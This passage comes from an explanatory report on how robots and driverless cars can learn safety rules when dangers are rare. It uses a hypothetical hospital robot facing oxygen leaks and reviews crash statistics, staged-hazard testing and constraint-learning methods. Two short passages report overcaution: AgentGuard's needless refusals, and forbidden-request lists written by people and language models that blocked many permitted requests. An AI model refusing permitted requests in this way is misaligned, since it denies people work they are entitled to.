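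The filter and the rewriting of weak principles also raised accuracy only slightly. With ICAI+, a language model reproduced 65.5 percent of choices, compared with 64.5 percent for the original method, a difference well within the margin of error. The principles did become less ambiguous. A simple majority vote among them matched the language model's decision 78 percent of the time, up from 73 percent.

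If the oxygen principle did stay on the list, its effect would depend on how the principles were combined. Clifford and colleagues used lists of 30 principles. In a majority vote, principles favouring short and friendly answers could outvote the one about oxygen. The researchers also tested a priority vote, which follows whichever applicable principle has been right most often. The oxygen principle would win that vote if it had been right every time, but the hot sauce principle could win with the same record.

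## Observations of human demonstrators and of driverless cars

The staff in the hospital example back out of every oxygen leak. Real porters might not, especially if they had steered hundreds of robots without ever encountering a leak.

### Learning the odds from experience

*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared people who read about a risk with people who discovered it by trial. In the study, 100 students in Haifa made a series of choices between two options for small amounts of money. Half of them read the odds on a screen. The others saw two buttons, one for each option. Pressing a button produced a random outcome from that option, and they could press the buttons as often as they liked before making a single choice that counted. Each percentage in the table comes from 25 students, and the first option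 in each row has the higher average payoff.

| First option | Second option | Chose the first after reading the odds | Chose the first after pressing buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |
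| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

In every row, the students who pressed buttons chose as if the rare outcome mattered less, though the difference in the second row could be due to chance. The third row is closest to the hospital's problem because the choice is between a small certain loss, such as a detour, and a small chance of a large loss. In that row, 36 percent of the students who read the odds took the risk, compared with 72 percent of those who learned them by pressing buttons.

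The stakes were tiny, since each point was worth 2 cents. Even the rarest outcome, at 2.5 percent, was 125 times as common as an oxygen leak.

Researchers disagree about the cause. The students stopped early, after a median of 15 presses across both buttons. If a button has a 10 percent chance of a large loss, there is a 48 percent chance that seven presses will never produce one. Averaged over the six problems, 78 percent of the students met the rare outcome less often than its probability predicts. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, explain that in 2006 Fox and Hadar attributed the whole effect to such small samples, but argue that it goes beyond sampling error.

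Results from the third problem suggest that small samples explain most of the effect. All 12 students who encountered the large loss less often than expected took the risk, compared with 6 of the 13 (46 percent) who encountered it at least as often as expected. That 46 percent is only ten points higher than the rate among students who had read the odds, and 13 people are too few to tell whether the difference is real.

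Larger samples might not remove the effect entirely, because people also seem to rely on what they saw last, and a rare outcome is less likely than a common one to have happened recently. Hertwig and colleagues predicted each choice from the average payoffs in one half of a student's presses. They predicted 75 percent of choices correctly from the second half and 59 percent from the first.

Klingebiel and Zhu offer another explanation: a sample leaves people less certain than a statement of the true odds does, and their choices reflect this. The pattern isn't confined to one group of students. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, describe systematic differences between choices based on description and choices based on experience. Their data come from 28 publications and are publicly available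 in *Multi-publication data set on experienced-based and description-based risky choice* (2018).

### What a rule miner would copy

The hospital would have a problem under any of these explanations. If 20 porters steered 500 runs each, about 18 of them would never have encountered a leak. A porter who drove through a faint leak without a fire might also learn the wrong lesson, because his experience would include a leak that did no harm, even though a single spark could have caused a disaster.

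A method that learned perfectly from such porters would learn their neglect too. If half of them drove on when the alarm sounded, the rule "oxygen alarm implies backing out" would have a confidence of 50 percent, and most mining algorithms would drop it. Methods that reject any constraint a demonstration breaks would drop this correct constraint after even one lucky drive through a leak.

Deleting failed runs would make this worse. If two porters drove through leaks and one started a fire, a hospital that deleted that run as a bad example would keep only the run in which nothing happened. Its log would then contain evidence that driving through leaks is safe.

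However, some trades train people for emergencies they may never meet. Airline pilots practise engine failures in simulators, and hospitals hold fire drills. Drills give people far more experience of an emergency than ordinary work, and the instructor can tell them the odds and the consequences. Two leaks handled by well-drilled porters are therefore much better evidence than two handled by porters who were guessing. A rule miner can't distinguish the trained porters from the guessing ones unless the log records their training.

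Professional experience without drills may have the opposite effect. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of a childhood vaccine that causes seizures in about 1 child in 14,000. They suggest that parents who read this figure may give it more weight than doctors who have vaccinated many children and rarely seen a reaction.

### Rare scenes in driving data

Driving records show that ordinary demonstrations rarely involve danger. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared the crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers in four US urban areas. According to Smart Cities Dive, the human drivers had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, or one about every 246,000 miles. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, estimates in its published benchmark that human drivers are in 0.21 crashes per million miles that seriously injure or kill someone,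 or one about every 4.8 million miles. Both figures exclude freeways.

A million miles of such driving should therefore include about four police-reported crashes, with an 81 percent chance of no serious crash. About half of all crashes are never reported to the police, so the actual number of minor crashes is higher.

Researchers who want unusual scenes have to search for them. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo did this for a public dataset of 4,021 short clips from both human and automated driving. The criteria for unusual scenes included road closures for construction, people in uniform directing traffic, rails at intersections, flooded roads and emergency vehicles blocking the way. In a trial on 6.39 million miles of driving, a program using these criteria selected 6,888 miles, or 0.1 percent. Human reviewers then rejected about 70 percent of the selection,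 leaving roughly 1 mile in 3,000.

That is about as rare as the hospital's oxygen leak, but it covers all kinds of unusual scenes combined. Flooded roads are only part of one category, so they must be much rarer.

The criteria also have to be written in advance, which limits the search to dangers someone has thought of. Xu and colleagues loosen this limit a little by adding hand-picked scenes and using a language model to look for unusual objects.

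Some scenes are rare only because of how a dataset was collected. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) introduces another collection of unusual driving scenes and classes night driving as rare because 88 percent of the scenes take place by day. Night driving is common on real roads, so more recording after dark would fill this gap, but flooded roads would still be hard to find.

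Even a dataset of rare scenes can give little weight to harm. Xu and colleagues asked trained raters to give a score out of 10 to each of three possible paths per scene. The raters deducted 2 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time and 1 point for needless braking or inefficiency, and they could deduct more if a path had several faults. A driving model gets the score of the best-rated path that it closely follows. If it follows none of them, its score falls with its distance from the paths, but never below 4.

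This scoring method is a reasonable way to compare models when several paths are acceptable, but it gives even a disastrous path a score of at least 4. If a model scores 8 on 99 scenes and runs over a pedestrian in the hundredth, its average falls only to 7.96, the same as if it had scored 4 for denting a bumper. The two best models that Xu and colleagues describe in detail scored 7.986 and 7.779, a gap about five times as large as the drop caused by the pedestrian's death.

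### Flooded roads and closed freeways

Waymo's driverless cars had repeated trouble with unusual scenes in 2026. In May, the company suspended service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and problems with cars driving into flooded areas (SFist, 2026). It had issued a recall over flooding two weeks earlier. A day after the suspension, it took its cars off freeways in four areas to improve how they handled construction zones.

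A second recall, in June, covered nearly 4,000 cars and followed 13 incidents in construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area during April and May (Curry, 2026, *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*). The affected cars were to avoid freeways until Waymo had updated their software.

The problem returned in November, when three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Another appeared to try to get past a traffic break, in which highway patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them. From 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways until it could show it had fixed the problem. The department's spokesman cited "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working. The order covers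 only California, but Waymo took its cars off freeways in every area where they used them, as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. There were five such areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

These reports describe what the cars did but don't attribute it to learning from demonstrations. The cars might have failed to detect the barriers, relied on an outdated map or followed a rule that was too narrow. A system with entirely handwritten rules could make the same mistakes, so the incidents aren't evidence against constraint learning in particular.

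Waymo's incidents show that knowing about a danger isn't always enough to prevent it. Construction closures and flooded roads were both on the list of unusual scenes that Waymo's researchers published in 2025. By November 2026, Waymo also had 13 recorded incidents in construction zones and had tried to correct the problem. The correction may have worked for closures like the earlier ones but not for the next one. Xu and colleagues report that freeway scenes are most common among clips of other vehicles cutting in, so a large collection of construction scenes might still include few freeway closures. But we can't tell from the public dataset what the cars learned from.

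Sometimes the danger is an unusual sequence of ordinary events. Teoh and colleagues describe a crash in which a vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit them, then dragged and probably further injured them. Teoh and colleagues say that this crash and a 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian were enough to shut down driverless programmes.

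### A good average can hide a rare failure

Waymo's analysis of its safety record covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is about 182 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,023. Waymo's cars were in about 3 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, where human drivers would have had about 58.

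Teoh and colleagues, who work for an institute funded by insurers, also found a large reduction using a different method. They read reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' driverless cars and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68 percent lower than human drivers'. The comparison covered only about 50 million miles. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives results by city, ranging from 76 percent lower in Phoenix to 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Together, the two analyses are strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than people do on city streets.

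Neither comparison includes freeways, so neither measures how well the cars handle a closed freeway lane. A car that drives into a construction zone also doesn't raise the crash rate unless it hits something, no matter how close it comes to the workers.

Even on city streets, a low crash rate is compatible with failing every time in a sufficiently rare condition. Suppose a hypothetical hazard causes the car to seriously injure someone whenever it occurs, and add those crashes to Waymo's record over the same distance:

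| How often the hazard occurs | Extra crashes | Injury crashes, compared with human drivers | Serious crashes, compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 82% fewer | 95% fewer |
| Once in 100 million miles | 3 | 82% fewer | 90% fewer |
| Once in 10 million miles | 27 | 80% fewer | 48% fewer |
| Once in 1 million miles | 271 | 56% fewer | Nearly 5 times as many |

The injury rate hardly changes until the hazard is fairly common. The rate of serious crashes is more informative. Waymo's cars had only about three serious crashes, which almost rules out the last two rows for the streets and conditions in which they drove. A hazard that occurs once in 100 million miles could easily go undetected. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because its cars haven't driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison.

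These rates also omit the number of victims. Waymo classifies each crash by the worst injury to anyone involved, so a crash that killed 20 people and a crash that broke one person's leg would each count once.

Waymo argues that its low crash rates show its cars can handle many of the challenging situations that people meet over a lifetime. This is convincing for hazards that its fleet meets regularly, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, but much less so for hazards that the fleet has met once or never. Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results are useful evidence about dangers that have killed people in human-driven cars, but they don't cover mistakes that only a driverless car would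 make.

The record also leaves out conditions that Waymo avoids. If it suspends service during a flood, its cars add no miles on flooded roads, much as the porters who avoid the storeroom add no runs with a leak. The cities in the analysis get hardly any snow. These limits make the service safer, but the crash rate can't predict what would happen if the cars drove in a flood or a snowstorm.

The crash rates also reflect more than what the software has learned. The cars can request information from a human when a situation is unusual, so people may have resolved some of the rare cases. The analysis combines many versions of the software, so its average can't show whether the latest version handles a particular hazard better or worse.

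Teoh and colleagues add that a lower crash rate than human drivers doesn't make a system "safe", because the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. They also warn that their results may not apply to new locations or other companies.

A regulator deciding whether driverless cars can handle closed freeway lanes needs data on closed freeway lanes. When Teoh and colleagues published their study in July 2026, Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of US state highway safety offices, said that driverless technology should be judged on data from millions of miles and not on a single viral video. That is good advice for the broader question of whether the cars are safer overall.

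A list of incidents doesn't give the failure rate, because it leaves out the times when the cars behaved correctly. If Waymo's cars had met 1,300 construction zones during the period of the 13 incidents, they would have failed in 1 percent of them. If they had met 130,000, the failure rate would have been 0.01 percent. A fair comparison with human drivers would also require data on how often they enter closed lanes.

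## Adding the missing dangers: staged hazards, failure records, expert questions and cautious defaults

A regulator who wants data on closed freeway lanes can stage closures on a test track or in a simulator instead of waiting for road crews to close real lanes. A hospital can do the same with oxygen leaks. Unlike changing a threshold or weight, staging hazards gives the learner information that the log doesn't contain.

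### Staging the danger

Suppose the hospital builds a simulator in which leaks occur on half of all runs instead of 1 in 5,000. In 10,000 simulated runs, the robot would encounter about 5,000 leaks in different rooms and at different hours, whereas copying the two real leaks would only repeat the same rooms and hours.

Danger rates measured in such a simulator are much too high. Importance sampling corrects them by weighting each simulated run by the probability of its conditions in the real world divided by their probability in the simulator. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) calls this weight the likelihood ratio. A run with a leak has a weight of 1/5,000 divided by 1/2, or 0.0004. If the robot mishandles 1 leak in 100, the 10,000 runs will include about 50 fires, and the estimated fire rate is 50 × 0.0004/10,000, or 1 in 500,000. A simulator with leaks at their natural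 rate would need 25 million runs to produce 50 fires.

The correction requires the true leak rate. If it assumes leaks occur on 1 run in 5,000 when they occur on 1 in 1,000, the estimated fire rate is five times too low. A robot can learn how to respond to a leak without knowing the rate, but it needs the rate to judge when to suspect one. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 5,000, and the alarm catches 99 percent of leaks and never sounds falsely. When the alarm is silent, the chance of a leak is about 1 in 500,000, and the robot should carry on. In the simulator, the chance is about 1 in 100, so a robot trained there without the correction would stop on every run.

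Staging hazards also makes training more efficient. A neural network learns by many small adjustments, each based on an average over a batch of examples. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, consider what happens when only a small share of examples, ρ, contains information about safety. The others contribute nothing to the adjustment on average but add noise. If ordinary examples are as noisy as dangerous ones, including them makes the variance of the adjustment at least 1/ρ times as large, which is 5,000 times for the oxygen leak. Liu and Feng consider the assumption of equal noise plausible early in training, when the network is still close to random. They also warn against training on crashes alone, because the network needs near misses to learn how a car can avoid a crash.

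Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, applied both ideas to testing driverless cars. They trained simulated traffic to drive normally most of the time and to make a dangerous move, such as cutting in, at selected moments. For training, they kept only the moments when a crash was possible. In one experiment this removed 99.3 percent of the data, and a standard method that used all the data failed to learn.

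On a simulated two-lane highway, estimating a car's crash rate to within about 30 percent took 190 million drives of 400 metres with ordinary testing and 91,000 with the hostile traffic. The hostile traffic raised the crash rate about 20,000-fold, from 1.58 per 10 million drives to 3.21 per thousand. Once the weights corrected for this, the estimates agreed with those from ordinary testing for each type of crash. Feng and colleagues then drove a real car among simulated vehicles on two test tracks. They reached the same precision in 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, whereas ordinary testing would have taken more than 20 million on each.

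A poorly designed sampler can still make a system look safer than it is. In one variant, the program trained on data generated by its own latest version, and its estimate of the crash rate was too low. Feng and colleagues show that the training data should come mainly from moves that the finished program would seldom choose. They also state that the estimate is unbiased only if the simulator can produce every sequence of events that could end in a crash. Their simulator varied the traffic and the shape of the road but not the weather, so it couldn't have revealed anything about floods. Adding more variables is difficult because, as Liu and Feng note, the variance of importance sampling can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

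### A pedestrian behind a truck

A robot may not learn to avoid a staged hazard even after meeting it many times. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, put a simulated car on a street where a parked truck hid a pedestrian until the pedestrian stepped into the road. A standard reinforcement learning program was still crashing after long training.

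Their own system, SAGE, hands control to an expert when a warning score passes a threshold, then trains on what the expert did. It computes the score from the predicted chance of a safety violation and its uncertainty about what will happen next. The threshold drops when recent predictions have been poor, so the expert takes over sooner in unfamiliar situations. In the pedestrian test, the expert was a program trained on human driving and human corrections. The car learned a safe response from it and later a smoother one.

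Hu and colleagues also generated dangerous scenes from 500 short recordings of driving from Waymo. They changed the paths of the surrounding vehicles to make risky encounters, such as sudden cut-ins, more likely. The table shows the share of drives that ended in a collision on the 100 scenes they kept for testing.

| Method | Original scenes | Generated dangerous scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning (SAC) | 21.2% | 43.8% |
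| Standard reinforcement learning (TD3) | 20.6% | 46.6% |
| Earlier method with a learned danger signal | 12.4% | 29.0% |
| SAGE | 8.8% | 13.2% |

SAGE drove only slightly slower than the standard programs, so it didn't avoid collisions just by driving slowly. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the expert from that of the warning score. A collision rate of 13 percent would be unacceptable on a real road, though these scenes are far more dangerous than ordinary traffic.

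Staging works best for dangers that are rare by nature. It can also help with those that demonstrators avoid, since a simulated robot can enter the storeroom with the unreliable valve without endangering anyone. But staging only covers dangers that someone has put into the simulator. The scene generator altered the paths of other vehicles, which could not have produced a flooded road. A hospital whose simulator included oxygen leaks but no MRI scanner would learn nothing about what the scanner's magnet does to a steel robot.

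### Learning from a few real failures

A record of real failures can contain a danger that no designer thought of. It also directly fixes rarity by selection, because the hospital only has to stop deleting its bad runs. Pooling records across hospitals helps with dangers that are rare by nature. If 100 hospitals each contributed 10,000 runs, the combined record would include about 200 leaks. Neither step helps with a danger that every porter avoids.

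A failure record usually shows that something went wrong but not why. In the forest rover study described earlier, Xu and colleagues took their 124 hazard images from 40 runs in which the rover got stuck and a person had to free it. They labelled the images from just before each failure as hazardous, but the labels didn't show which part of the picture mattered. A model could fit them by recognizing the log, the colour of the bark or the light in that part of the forest.

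The ordinary models fitted the labels very well but failed on the other type of hazard. They predicted a hazard in at most 1.5 percent of those test images, and in 70 to 90 percent of the tests they detected none. We would expect this if the models had relied on details of particular scenes, although Xu and colleagues didn't identify those details.

Their remedy, GAFT, uses a second dataset, which has no hazard labels. It contains 15,223 pairs of colour and depth images that a legged robot recorded while walking through forest. For each pair, the program estimated where the ground was and marked everything within 5 metres that stood 5 to 50 centimetres above it, giving more weight to closer objects. It then trained an existing image model to focus on the marked areas, with a penalty for drifting too far from what the model had already learned. After that, it trained a simple classifier on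 the rover's failures. The finished system needs only an ordinary camera.

GAFT found 36 percent of the images showing the unfamiliar type of hazard, while the original image model found 5 percent. About three quarters of GAFT's alarms were correct. That is a large gain from so few failures, but GAFT still missed nearly two thirds of the hazards. The results also depended heavily on the random starting point of training. Xu and colleagues tested GAFT only on recorded images, so they don't know whether a rover using it would get stuck less often.

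Both types of hazard in the test happened to stick up from the ground. A ditch lies below ground level, so the same procedure would give it no weight. For the hospital, the equivalent of marking nearby objects would be telling the program that oxygen and sparks matter, and someone would have to know that already.

Rules drawn from failures can also forbid too much, as with the needless refusals under AgentGuard. The hospital should therefore test any rule from its failure record on ordinary runs as well as on leaks.

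### Asking about what hasn't happened

An expert can answer a question about a leak that has never occurred, which avoids the limit that Rajaraman and colleagues proved for experts who comment only on states the robot visits. The difficulty is choosing which questions to ask. If a log records 200 yes-or-no facts about each run, there are 19,900 pairs of facts, and asking about every pair would take more than 330 hours at a minute per question. There are also about 1.3 million combinations of three facts.

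Hazard analysis is a way to search for dangers without checking every combination. In a hazard and operability study, a method from the chemical industry, a team divides a plant into parts and writes down what each part should do. It then uses a fixed list of guide words, such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse", to identify possible deviations, and asks what could cause each one and what would follow. For the air in a hospital room, "more" could mean more oxygen than usual. The team would then ask which of a robot's actions could start a fire in such air, and charging its battery would be one of the first answers. The team could therefore identify the danger of charging a robot beside an oxygen cylinder even if no robot had ever been near one.

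A language model could quickly draft such a list, and might include accidents at other hospitals that the team had never heard of. But the entries would only be candidates. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati found that lists of forbidden requests, written by a person and by language models, blocked many requests that the policies allowed.

Nobody can prove that a list of dangers is complete, but comparing independent lists can show roughly how many are missing. Suppose one team names 40 dangers, another names 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The second team found 24 of the first team's 40, or 60 percent. If it also found 60 percent of all dangers, the total is 50. The teams have named 46 between them, so about four are missing.

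This estimate assumes that the teams worked independently and that every danger was equally easy to think of. Both teams will tend to name the obvious dangers and overlook the obscure ones, which makes the estimate too low. Two language models trained on much the same text could miss so many of the same dangers that their lists would be nearly identical. A second check is to collect hospital accidents that neither team knows about and count how many the list covers. This check relies on real accidents, so it can't show whether the list covers dangers that have never hurt anyone.

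The answers also need checking. A porter who has never dealt with an oxygen leak may suggest waiting in the room for help, when the right response is to leave. An oxygen engineer would know more about fire but less about steering a robot through a crowded ward, so the hospital should ask both. Questions with known answers could help identify careless respondents, but a porter who is right about wet floors may still be wrong about oxygen. Running the proposed response in a simulator is a better test if the simulator models fires realistically.

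One advantage of an expert's answer over a demonstration is that it may be more cautious. In the experiment by Hertwig and colleagues, students were half as likely to risk a large loss when they read the odds as when they learned them by pressing buttons. A porter who reads that 1 run in 5,000 has a leak may therefore describe a more cautious response than he would make after 500 uneventful runs. The cautious response is probably the one to record for a safety rule.

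An expert's answer covers only the situation described in the question. If the hospital asks what to do when the oxygen alarm sounds, it won't learn what to do about a leak in a room where the alarm is broken.

### Forbidding what nobody has demonstrated

The hospital can also forbid actions by default and allow one only if the demonstrations show that it is safe. Most methods in earlier sections do the opposite and allow an action unless the data justify a rule against it.

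*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes CoCoRL, a method that permits only mixtures of demonstrated behaviour. Suppose the log records each porter's average minutes per run in corridors and close to beds. One porter averages 6 minutes in corridors and 0 near beds, and another averages 2 and 2. A robot that averages 4 and 1 is exactly halfway between them. If safety means keeping some weighted sum of the two figures below a limit, and both porters do so, the robot does too, whatever the weights and the limit are. The same is true for any number of such limits at once. The method forbids an average of 2 and 3 because it isn't a mixture of the two porters' averages.

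The method works even if the porters' goals are unknown and their behaviour is inefficient. But every demonstrated behaviour must be safe, and the true constraints must be limits on weighted sums of features recorded in the log. Lindner and colleagues also prove that a guarantee can't extend beyond the permitted set without more assumptions, because for any behaviour outside it, there are possible constraints that would allow every demonstration but forbid that behaviour.

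In tests at a simulated four-way junction, CoCoRL kept the car safe throughout, even when it had learned from cars turning left and right and had to go straight on. Methods that inferred a reward instead of constraints often broke the speed limit or drove too close to other cars. CoCoRL's safety reduced its performance, and it needed about 200 demonstrations to do well. When it couldn't find a permitted way to drive, the car stopped in front of the junction and earned no reward.

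Constraint learning with neural networks can have a similar drawback. Yoo and Seo (2025) observe in *DIAL* that constraints learned from demonstrations of a single task tend to treat unexplored areas as unsafe, which can leave a robot with no acceptable way to do a new task. They recommend using demonstrations of many tasks and letting the user adjust the level of caution.

CoCoRL's guarantee applies to average costs, so it has the same problem with rare events as the guarantee from Kim and colleagues. When the program estimates the averages from a sample, the guarantee allows a margin of error. A robot that ignored every leak would add 0.0002 to the average cost. Under the guarantee's formula, reducing the margin to that size would require more than 12.5 million runs of each demonstrated behaviour.

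The guarantee fails if the log doesn't record the dangerous condition. Suppose the log contains only position and speed. Porters have driven through the room safely on thousands of days without a leak, so driving through it during a leak looks the same in the log as what they demonstrated, and the program permits it. The theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes that the recorded features determine the cost, and they don't. No cautious default based on these records can help, because they don't distinguish the dangerous run from a safe one.

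Adding the oxygen level to the log would solve that problem but might create another. If the level was normal on every logged run, a robot could be sure of staying within the demonstrated behaviour only by avoiding every room that might have a leak, which in a hospital could be most rooms.

### A middle course

Positive-unlabeled learning forbids some undemonstrated behaviour but not all of it. It treats the demonstrations as positive examples, known to be safe, and the runs of a reward-seeking agent as unlabeled. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Peng and Billard, 2024) gives a procedure for deciding which parts of the unlabeled runs to forbid.

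The agent starts from the same places as the expert, and the program keeps the runs that earn more reward than the demonstrations, because those runs probably broke a constraint somewhere. It measures the distance from each state in these runs to the nearest demonstrated states and labels the state unsafe if that distance exceeds a threshold. It then trains a classifier on the safe and unsafe states, updates the agent and repeats. With a threshold of zero, almost every state that nobody demonstrated is labeled unsafe, and a higher threshold forbids fewer states.

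In one test, a simulated robot arm had to infer stricter speed limits from 30 demonstrations. It broke them on 3.5 percent of its steps, compared with 28.1 percent for the neural network method of Anwar and colleagues. In another, an arm had to learn to avoid tall cylinders from ten demonstrations. The learned constraint covered at least 94 percent of the forbidden space, and the arm entered that space on fewer than 1 percent of its steps. However, more than half of the space the constraint ruled out was safe.

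This approach suits dangers that are rare in demonstrations because people avoid them. If every porter walks around the storeroom, an agent that goes through it is far from any demonstrated state. Whether an oxygen leak also counts as far depends on how the program measures distance. Peng and Billard say that choosing the threshold can be tricky and that performance also depends on the distance measure.

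When the features have different units, the program rescales each one by its standard deviation, which makes rare events stand out. If an alarm sounds in 1 record in 5,000, a record with an alarm is about 71 standard deviations away from one without. If the lift is busy half the time, a record with a busy lift is only 2 standard deviations away from one without. The program would therefore detect an alarm that no demonstration contained, if the agent's simulator produced one. It would detect a harmless rare event, such as a burst balloon, just as readily, and might forbid the robot to pass that too.

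### When the robot meets something unfamiliar

A hospital can't list every danger in advance, but its robots can watch for anything unusual and switch to a fallback, such as stopping and calling for help. If stopping is safe, even a crude detector is worth having. If a detector catches 90 percent of leaks but also stops the robot on 1 percent of harmless runs, and each needless stop counts as a loss of 10 units, those stops add an average loss of 0.1 units per run. Catching the leaks avoids an average loss of 180 units per run, compared with a robot that ignores them all. The larger problem may be that staff would answer about 100 calls for every two leaks and might stop hurrying.

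The warning score in SAGE is a detector of this kind. In Hu and colleagues' tests on a real wheeled robot, the system reached its goal in all 80 trials, while a program that only imitated demonstrations did so in 33 of 80. Eighty successes in a row rule out failure rates above about 4 percent with 95 percent confidence, so they provide little evidence about rare conditions. A hospital would rely on the score most when sensors fail or a scene is highly unusual, but Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the score may be wrong in those situations, which could make the expert take over too late.

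Stopping can also be the wrong response. A car that stops on a railway crossing is in more danger than one that keeps going. A delivery robot that stops in a room full of oxygen may still have a warm motor and a live battery, and may block the door. If stopping prevents only half of the fires, the detector saves 90 units per run instead of 180. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, point out that a failure can leave a robot unable to continue its original plan, so designers have to provide for recovery, a safe way to end the task, or assistance.

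One alternative to stopping is to steer back towards familiar conditions. *TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) does this for robot arms that pick up objects. Ahmed and Begum photograph the workspace, build a realistic virtual copy of it in about 20 minutes, and let the arm fail there. By moving and turning the objects and adding noise, they collect about 500 attempts per task, of which about 40 percent fail. From these, the program learns to predict the lowest safety score that the arm will reach during the rest of the attempt. It uses the lowest score instead of the average so that many good moments can't hide a single disastrous one. When the predicted score approaches zero, the program adjusts the arm's movement in the direction that raises the score.

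A policy on a real arm had failed when conditions changed, and this made it succeed consistently. But Ahmed and Begum claim this assurance only for the range they staged, in which objects move up to 5 centimetres and turn up to 30 degrees. The safety score also measures whether the arm can see, recognize and grasp the object, so oxygen in the room wouldn't affect it.

A sensible fallback for a delivery robot might be to go back the way it came, because that route was passable a moment ago. The hospital would have to test this in staged leaks and evacuations, since a robot reversing down a corridor full of people could cause an accident. The fallback would also have to trigger early, because a robot that recognizes a leak only in the middle of the room has to run its motor to get out.

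Liu and Feng also suggest making the dangerous events themselves less common. Their example for cars is roadside sensors that can see round corners and warn approaching vehicles. The hospital could replace the unreliable valve in the storeroom and fit the oxygen supply with a valve that shuts automatically when the pressure drops.
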